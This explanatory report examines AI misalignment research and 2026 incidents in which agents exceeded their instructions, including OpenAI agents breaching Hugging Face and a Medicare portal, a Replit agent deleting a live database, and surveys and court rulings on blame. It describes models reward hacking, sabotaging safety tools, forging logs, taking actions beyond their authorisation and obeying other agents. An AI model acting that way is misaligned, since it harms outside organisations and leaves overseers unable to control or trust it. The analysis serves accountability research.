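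Telling a model not to do something can trigger that behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with thousands of harmless ones. During training, they told the model to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never said they were Hitler without that instruction, but almost always did with it when the question used the format of those 90 answers. Many also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, though the rates varied a lot between training runs. Someone who told the model never to do this would have specified clearly what they wanted, but training had made the words a cue for the opposite.

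### Learning to cheat

The models in these experiments learned from examples that people supplied. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they trained a model by rewarding it for code that passed tests. The model could also pass by cheating, a form of specification gaming. The researchers told it about possible cheats, either in the prompt or by training it earlier on invented documents such as fake articles.

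The models learned to cheat pervasively, "unsurprisingly", the researchers told CyberScoop. They were surprised that the models also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues in tests. According to The Decoder, when the researchers asked a model to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Later safety training made the model behave well in chat but not when programming.

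MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the invented documents did not increase misalignment on their own, which suggests that the increase came from learning to cheat. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour. The model still cheated, but with permission, much as the assistant in Betley's experiment still wrote insecure code when a teacher asked for it. The experiments with the Hitler answers suggest some caution about this remedy, because training instructions of this sort can become triggers.

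Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly because they don't have its models or training system. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, followed the same design at the UK's AI Security Institute using models with public weights. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but the training still rewarded successful cheating. All four models learned to cheat under most of the training settings. The researchers had given them a conflicting instruction and objective, and the models ended up satisfying the objective.

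The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues compared the models with copies trained the same way but with the cheats disabled. When invented documents supplied the knowledge of the cheats, Olmo 32B became clearly more misaligned than its comparison copy. The smaller Olmo 7B reached higher rates of misalignment, but its comparison copy had also drifted towards misalignment, so cheating might not explain all of the change. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, changed very little when the prompt supplied this knowledge, and its misalignment score fell when both the documents and the prompt were used.

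One run of Olmo 7B had an overall misalignment score of 12.8%, which is the average of six tests. It framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, and its rate in each of the others was 5.5% or less:

65 ÷ 6 ≈ 10.8 of the 12.8 points

The model misbehaves often in one kind of situation and seldom in the others, so the score doesn't mean that it misbehaves in about one situation in eight.

Unlike in Anthropic's study, the invented documents also raised the misbehaviour scores of two of the four models before any training by reward. Some of the misbehaviour in those two models may come from reading about cheating rather than from learning to cheat. Other researchers trained two open models on a more varied set of coding tasks without such documents. The models learned to cheat often but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. There is therefore strong evidence that rewarding cheating produces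 more cheating, but whether it also makes a model behave worse elsewhere depends on the model and the training in ways that researchers can't yet predict.

### Apes and actors

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but researchers collected such stories without working out how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

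Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in AI research. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him by posing as a blind person. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and then reported that the models could deliberately underperform. We would expect the same result if the models were simply following instructions.

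Summerfield and colleagues also worry that an alarming story can make an ordinary result seem sinister. A model told both to finish its task no matter what and to shut down may do either, and a researcher may say that it resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better might be inconsistent in the same way, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They do accept some findings, including that OpenAI's o3 hacked chess games, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of them.

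Summerfield and colleagues' paper came out before MacDiarmid's study and is mostly about scheming, so its criticisms don't all apply here. Betley and colleagues measured how often the effect occurred, compared it with the results of training on secure code, and published in a peer-reviewed journal. The criticisms apply better to the studies of cheating. Golechha and colleagues found that the original tests could count gibberish, misunderstood questions and academic discussion as misalignment, and they corrected this. They also ran the comparison with cheats disabled, the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and found the effect clear in some models but not in others.

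The language people use to describe these models remains a problem. Josep Curto, a business school academic quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says the insecure-code model has no free will and is only predicting text, but he also says that models can learn to "pretend" to be aligned. Summerfield and colleagues object to this word in particular, because pretending requires an identity of one's own to hide, and a model can take on many identities. They compare models to actors, much as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe chatbots as playing characters.

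The comparison works well when the prompt assigns the role, but a question about making a quick buck doesn't assign the role of a gangster. If the insecure-code model was playing one, training must have made that role more likely. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn "conditional personas" that particular cues trigger. Nobody chose the gangster role or wanted the model to play it, so the role-playing view doesn't show that the model did only what people specified.

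A model playing a role may still write that AI should enslave humans without trying to bring that about. Cheating on tests is more plausibly intentional, because it earns a reward. Building on the earlier button test, researchers could guarantee that the code will pass whatever the model does, tell the model this, and see whether it still cheats. Golechha and colleagues instead disabled the cheats, which removes the opportunity to cheat but not the reason. If the model stopped cheating once a pass was guaranteed, that would be evidence that it had cheated in order to pass, though not that it understood what it was doing or had chosen its own goals.

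Experiments on a model can't show who is to blame for its flaws. Two companies could release models with exactly the same weights after someone slipped insecure code into the training data. One company might have checked its data carefully and tested the finished model, but missed the code because the attacker had hidden it well. The other might have known about the code and released the model anyway. Every experiment would give the same results on both models, so investigators would have to look at the companies' records to find out which was at fault.

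## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report and let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying the agents' logs, which companies seldom let outsiders see. Two of the researchers work for METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

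### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model, which did most of the hacking. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of text that proves it got in. Each agent was told to use one specified vulnerability and that any other approach would fail. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

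Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, nobody can break in through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that were stuck got onto the internet and began leaving messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

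According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that came up in these messages were among the 198:

share per unsolved task: 0.93 ÷ 198 ≈ 0.0047

share per other task: 0.07 ÷ 700 = 0.0001

So an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

The agents also didn't need the attack to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained. But the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check this. They broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code, largely in the hope of learning how to fool the check they expected.

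OpenAI says a main cause was agents trying to look up solutions. METR thinks they were mostly trying to understand the scorer. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found that 97 were looking for information about the scorer and 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't check these classifications closely, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test rather than damage Hugging Face.

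The agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem, suggest that some knew they were exceeding what the user had authorised, although Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Even the agent that had found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

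### Other cases

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* (2026) reports that on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent visited a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had clearly told the agent "no", and that the agent found a way round. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

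Documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show delays in reporting the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding it, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later.

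Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Decoder reports that METR has described similar incidents at Anthropic, in which agents left their test environments to cheat.

Agents also exceed their instructions in ordinary use. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin said a coding agent made by Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

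The Hugging Face, Medicare and Replit cases compare as follows:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Replit database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did people tell the agent to do? | Break into a test program through one specified vulnerability | Find information about public spending on medicine | Help build an app, then change nothing without permission |
| What did it have permission to do? | Attack its own test target, alone and offline | Look up public information online | Nothing that changed the code or data, once Lemkin had called a halt |
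| What did its operators foresee? | Hacking inside the test; staff had seen agents break limits before, but not an attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI says it didn't intend the agent's actions | Lemkin expected the agent to obey |
| Which human choices made the harm possible? | OpenAI switched off safeguards, set impossible tasks and restarted testing after warnings | OpenAI ran the agent without the usual safeguards; the agency kept an old, vulnerable portal online | Replit let the agent alter live data |
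| Who found out, and when? | Hugging Face, which announced the breach on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI, by 12 August | Lemkin, while he was using the agent |

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another run of the same test, where agents were again exchanging messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents crashed an internal service by overloading it. OpenAI repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed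 to act on others.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. That may partly excuse those leaders, but it is a poor excuse for the company, since other employees had seen the agents' messages. Seeing that agents were escaping a test of their hacking ability did not require foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself wider access to the computer, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

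In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack computers outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. The company also says its system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody had switched it on for the original tests. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made when it already knew what to look for, but they suggest that the attack depended heavily on how people had set up the original tests.

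### Were the agents carrying out instructions?

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said on 25 September that AI companies have sometimes described systems as beyond human control, but that audit trails later showed the systems had followed their instructions. He compared this to telling a tool to do something and the tool doing it, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. The article doesn't identify the audit trails.

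His claim is ambiguous, because telling someone to reach a goal is different from telling them to take a particular step. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to fetch a book from the library by five o'clock, but the library is shut, so the assistant breaks a window and takes the book. The assistant was carrying out the manager's instruction, although the manager never told the assistant to break a window.

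Like the assistant, the Medicare agent chose a step of its own: OpenAI gave it a research question, and it decided to get round the portal's refusal. Ferguson's claim is true of the research question but not of that decision. In a misconfigured test, the claim might be true of both the goal and the agent's actions. If someone mistakenly connects an agent to a real company's computers and tells it to attack them, the agent can break in by doing exactly as it was told.

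The Hugging Face agents fit his description much less well. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions ruled out every route to the flag except one. OpenAI asked them to break into a program in a particular way, but they pursued a slightly different goal, which was to get a pass mark by any route. Lemkin's agent is a simpler counterexample because, by Lemkin's account, it did what he had told it not to do.

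Many of the Hugging Face agents were following instructions from other agents. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents whose logs METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. In one case, an agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. An audit trail would show an agent carrying out an instruction, although no human had given it.

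Ferguson could reply that people were still behind what the research model did, because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. That is true, but training a model to persist isn't the same as instructing it to attack a company, so the reply supports only the weakest of the four readings of "specify", on which human choices determine the behaviour.

He can also argue that developers should be liable without the claim about audit trails. OpenAI set the tasks, switched off the safeguards and resumed testing after the warnings, whatever instructions the agents had. The claim could even weaken his case. If developers were liable only when an agent did as they instructed, OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the instruction to use only the specified vulnerability.

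### Did the agents have aims?

Ferguson also objected to describing agents as having "wills and desires of their own". Under the formal definitions of intent discussed earlier, the logs are some evidence that the agents had aims. They kept working for days after they could produce the right flag, which makes sense only given their mistaken belief about the scorer. Someone predicting their behaviour from the real scoring rule would have expected them to stop.

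The agent that sent out hundreds of assignments was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's computers and the test programs. When the agents it had assigned found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. We would expect this if the attack was a means to an end, but METR notes that the agent's log ends soon afterwards, so the agent may have run out of time. The button test requires varying the agents' circumstances to check which explanation is right, and nobody did this.

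The evidence for strong autonomy is weaker. Some agents adopted goals that no person had given them, but they got these from other agents, and many did so without much deliberation. OpenAI attributes the habit of cooperating to training in which agents worked together through an official tool. An agent that adopts a goal from a message board hasn't obviously chosen it for itself, any more than an agent that gets its goal from a user has.

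### The word "rogue"

News organisations quickly described the models as rogue, in July headlines such as Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI's August summary calls the behaviour "misaligned" and doesn't use the word "rogue". It says that some agents pursued "out-of-bounds strategies" and warns that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

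The word "rogue" can be convenient for other companies too. The agents had used computing space that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said that "the rogue agent" had used an access point the customer had left open, and that Modal's platform was not at fault. He may well have been right about the platform, but the phrase "the rogue agent" leaves out whose agent it was.

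Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made a similar criticism of OpenAI, calling its July announcement a masterclass in marketing. OpenAI's chief executive had thanked Hugging Face for its "partnership", whereas Gebru said Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to exploit security flaws. Her description includes the human role, but it could also suggest that somebody at OpenAI had aimed the bots at Hugging Face, and there is no evidence of that. Willison files the case under "accidental cyberattacks", which avoids that suggestion but makes the warnings easy to forget.

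"Rogue" seems accurate if it means only that the agents broke their instructions. Using the word this way doesn't excuse the company. People called Nick Leeson a rogue trader after his hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, but they also blamed the bank's managers, who had let him both make trades and run the office that settled them. Surveys can test whether the word leads people to blame companies less.

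### What incident reports can't show

We can't tell from public reports how often agents exceed their instructions, because nobody knows how many incidents go unnoticed. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if the company hadn't reported it. OpenAI had found the breach while reviewing "billions" of runs, and by the time of the hearing it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. We can't calculate a rate from these figures, because an organisation may have encountered one agent or 700.

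Incident reports are also hard to compare across companies, because some companies find a larger share of their incidents than others. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and finds 80% of them, while another has 200 and finds 10%. If both publish everything they find, the first reports 80 incidents and the second reports 20, so the second looks four times as safe although it had twice as many incidents. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

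Companies don't always publish what they find. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

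Early accounts can also be wrong. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of those sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the timeline published after the November release, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

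METR's investigation is the best independent evidence about any of these incidents, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the report. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so on those questions we rely mostly on OpenAI's own account.

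There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the logs. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the logs contained false entries that agents had inserted while testing ways to fool the scorer. The ones METR found were small and obvious, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

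Even an accurate log is limited evidence of motive, because the chain of thought, the text a model writes before acting, may leave out part of what produced the action. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing the work.

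## Studies of whom people blame

Critics of the word "rogue" say that readers will blame a company less if a report describes its AI agent as acting on its own. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) similarly suggested that people who see intentions in a language model may hold the model responsible instead of its developers. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises the same concern about legislation, some of which now describes software as "making" decisions.

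Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which people read a short story about a harm and say who was at fault. The results are easy to misread, because people can blame a machine without excusing its makers. For example, someone might rate the machine's blame at 30 out of 100 and its makers' at 90. People can also think a machine was at fault without wanting anyone to punish it.

### Blaming the machine

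Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about harm involving an AI system, such as one in which the system deleted a business's data. They then divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. But the AI received a share in only 97 of 389 divisions of fault.

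People who blamed the AI had different reasons. One person gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data and the deployer none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 20% of the fault for revealing a confidential manuscript, but said it was up to the deployer to teach it not to.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and takes money, varying how much the AI decided for itself. About 160 people in the UK and the US each read one version and rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

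| What the user asked for | What the AI chose | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | Neither the goal nor the means | 87 | 47 |
| Money | To hack bank accounts | 50 | 74 |
| Nothing harmful | To seek power, and to hack bank accounts to get it | 49 | 73 |

When the AI chose the crime, which takes only weak autonomy, people blamed the user 37 points less and the AI 26 points more. The ratings barely changed when the AI also chose its own goal, which takes strong autonomy. People seem to care mainly about whether the AI chose the harmful step.

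This experiment changed what happened, not just how it was described, so it doesn't show that people use machines as scapegoats. A user who asks for a theft has done something worse than one who asks for money, and deserves more blame.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. The person's blame averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. Other comparisons give different results. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a human, a group and a robot received similar blame. They also cite a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and others, which found that when a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. That fits Elish's warning that blame can fall on the nearest human operator.

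People sometimes hold a machine more responsible just because it seems independent. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes research in which people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy didn't directly contribute to the task. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, people held an AI system more responsible for a work of art if they had read a description of the system as an artist rather than as an artist's tool.

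### Excusing the company

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether wording alone leads people to excuse a company. They gave each of 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions that stated the same facts in different words. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by how responsible each was for various harms.

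The wording made no detectable difference. For developers and deployers, the results were about 6.4 times as likely under no effect as under an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. They count any ratio above 3 as moderate evidence of no effect.

However, the way people divide responsibility can change without affecting the ranking. For example, a reader might give the company 60% of the responsibility, the user 25% and the AI 15%. If different wording changes this to 45%, 30% and 25%, the company's share falls by a quarter, but the ranking stays the same.

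Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people alarming articles about AI, to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. These readers came to see AI as worse for society, but how they ranked users and developers probably changed little or not at all. So the rankings may be hard to shift with any general text about AI. A news story that calls an agent rogue might have more effect, because it is about the harm itself.

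Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, varied the description of the harm. They gave 122 American students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous cure, which put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" when it recommended the cure. In the other, a company had designed Dr. A.I., which generated a recommendation. Students rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

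Students' ratings of the company's responsibility averaged 72 when the story presented the AI as an agent and 69 when it presented the AI as an instrument, the opposite of what critics of the word "rogue" would predict. Ratings of the AI averaged about 50 in both versions. Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that the agent wording lowered the company's responsibility (p = 0.036), based on a regression that accounted for students' experience with AI. In that regression, the effect of the wording could vary with experience, so the result may not apply to the average student and is weak evidence that the wording excused the company.

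The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The two groups had 57 and 65 students, and the company's ratings had a standard deviation of 22.8. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the averages at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference would have to be about:

2.8 × 22.8 × √(1/57 + 1/65) ≈ 12 points

Both versions also ended with the victims' families preparing to sue the company, which may have reminded everyone whom to hold responsible.

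In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tried to make people see an AI as having a mind. In one experiment, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. Half of them read that the AI was called Tony, liked playing the guitar and could make intentional decisions. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its management team, the programmer, the company and the government. The added description raised the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%, each a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

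The fall in the company's share was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts evidence in one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Joo also hadn't predicted which of the human parties would benefit, and checking several made it more likely that one would appear to benefit by chance.

In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI's blame rose from 2.4 to 3.0 and the company's from 5.6 to 6.0, though the company's increase could be due to chance. Joo therefore warns that the result depends on how researchers measure blame.

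A fixed total can make a company seem to be excused when nobody has excused it. Suppose a reader thinks the company deserves 9 points of blame out of 10 and the AI deserves 1. A new description persuades the reader that the AI deserves 3, without changing the reader's opinion of the company:

company's share before: 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%

company's share after: 9 ÷ (9 + 3) = 75%

The company's share falls by 15 percentage points even though the reader blames it exactly as much as before.

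American juries often have to divide fault into percentages too, but they can't assign any to an AI system because it isn't a legal person. After their mock jurors divided the fault, Nguyen and colleagues told them this and asked them to divide it again without the AI. For the confidential manuscript, three participants had each first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The last column of the table shows what their new answers would mean for a victim who lost $100,000, under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault.

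| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim's compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Raised the victim's and user's shares and cut the deployer's | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

If the deployer should take on the AI's whole share of the blame, then 73% of the divisions that had blamed the AI wrongly moved some of that share to the victim or the user. The 73% includes people who simply raised everyone else's share in proportion. In 27% of the divisions, the victim or the user received more blame than proportional scaling would have given them.

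This suggests that a company can benefit when jurors first think of the AI as a culprit, even though the law won't let them blame it. But everyone in the experiment first divided the fault with the AI included, then divided it again without the AI, so we can't tell how much fault jurors would have assigned to the deployer if they had never considered blaming the AI.

Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people don't readily excuse developers. Their study added a developer to two versions of the bank story. In the first, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite tests showing that it could attack banks. In the second, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had skipped the tests. The developer's blame didn't differ significantly between the two, although the AI was more independent in the second. However, the user in the second version had asked only for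 money, so the developer was the obvious human to blame. This could have masked any reduction in the developer's blame due to the AI's independence.

Adding the developer reduced blame for the user but left blame for the AI largely unchanged. Describing the AI more technically also reduced blame for the user. When the story presented a single AI, the average blame for a user who had asked only for money was 50. It was 28 for the same request when Carro and Lagnado split the system into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. A detailed account of an agent's parts might therefore excuse people more than a dramatic word like "rogue" does, though this comparison concerns users, not companies.

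### Punishing the machine

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Gabriel Lima and colleagues, 2021) reports two surveys of more than 3,500 people in total. Respondents wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't think the agents had mental states, or that punishment would deter anyone or give the machines what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine. Joo cites research in which people were more inclined to punish AI systems they saw as more capable of thinking and planning.

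Someone who wants a court to punish a machine may also want it to punish the company. In another study by Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues summarise, people held both developers and users responsible for harm machines had caused, and expected developers to pay more.

### Survey answers and deserved blame

The results depend heavily on the story. Nguyen and colleagues' participants gave the AI some fault in 40% of their divisions of fault for the leaked manuscript, but in fewer than 10% for a story about a weight-loss plan. The stories also state in a few sentences who did what, whereas the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach couldn't settle every question about motive even with the agents' logs.

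Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers and, unlike jurors, don't have to defend them to each other. Nguyen and colleagues partly addressed this by later showing participants a calculator that converted their fault percentages into dollars. Some participants also learned of rules with thresholds, where a small change in fault could eliminate the victim's compensation or make the deployer liable for far more. They rarely changed their answers enough to cross those thresholds, but no real money was at stake.

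None of these experiments tests the effect of the word "rogue". Researchers could give two groups the same account of the Hugging Face breach, one referring to "rogue agents" and the other to "OpenAI's agents", and ask each group to rate how much they blame the company on a separate scale. They would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Such an experiment still wouldn't show the effect of reading such headlines for years, which is why *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls for research that follows people over time.

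Even a larger survey couldn't show who deserves blame. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and cut the deployer's from 40% to 30% after learning only that the law can't hold an AI at fault. That is no reason to think the victim had been more careless or the deployer more careful.

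## Laws and court rulings

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay, so Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

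In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

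Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and the tribunal didn't need to know. The issue was whether the airline had taken enough care over what it told customers, so it didn't matter whether a neural network had produced the answer or an employee had typed it in beforehand. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy because the false statement was on the airline's own website.

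In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026.

Under the ban, defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was at fault. If a patient sues the developer of the AI agent that deleted a clinic's old records, the developer can't argue that the agent chose to delete them. It can argue that the clinic caused the loss by keeping no backups, or that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to delete records while tidying a calendar.

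That last argument may rest on the same facts as the banned one, since developers often fail to foresee what an agent does because it chooses its own steps. AB 316 only stops a defendant from using the agent's autonomy itself as a defense. The patient must still prove negligence or some other ground for liability, and the law doesn't apply to criminal prosecutions.

Lawmakers can hold companies liable without believing that AI systems do only what people specify. AB 316 defines AI partly as a system that varies in its "level of autonomy". The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill about chatbots and children, defines a chatbot partly as a service whose responses are "not fully predetermined by the developer or operator", according to the text on GovInfo.

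### AI as a product

Because product liability doesn't require proof of negligence, people harmed by AI systems have a reason to argue that these systems are products. But American courts have often hesitated to apply product liability to software, and especially to words and ideas.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had been having intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expression in the chatbots' messages. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech.

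Judges assume that a claimant's factual allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so Conway didn't find that the app was defective or that it had caused Setzer's death. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided the case, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Her distinction between design and expression will be hard to apply to trained models. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. But if training makes a chatbot likely to encourage lonely users to depend on it, the harmful design is largely a tendency to say certain things.

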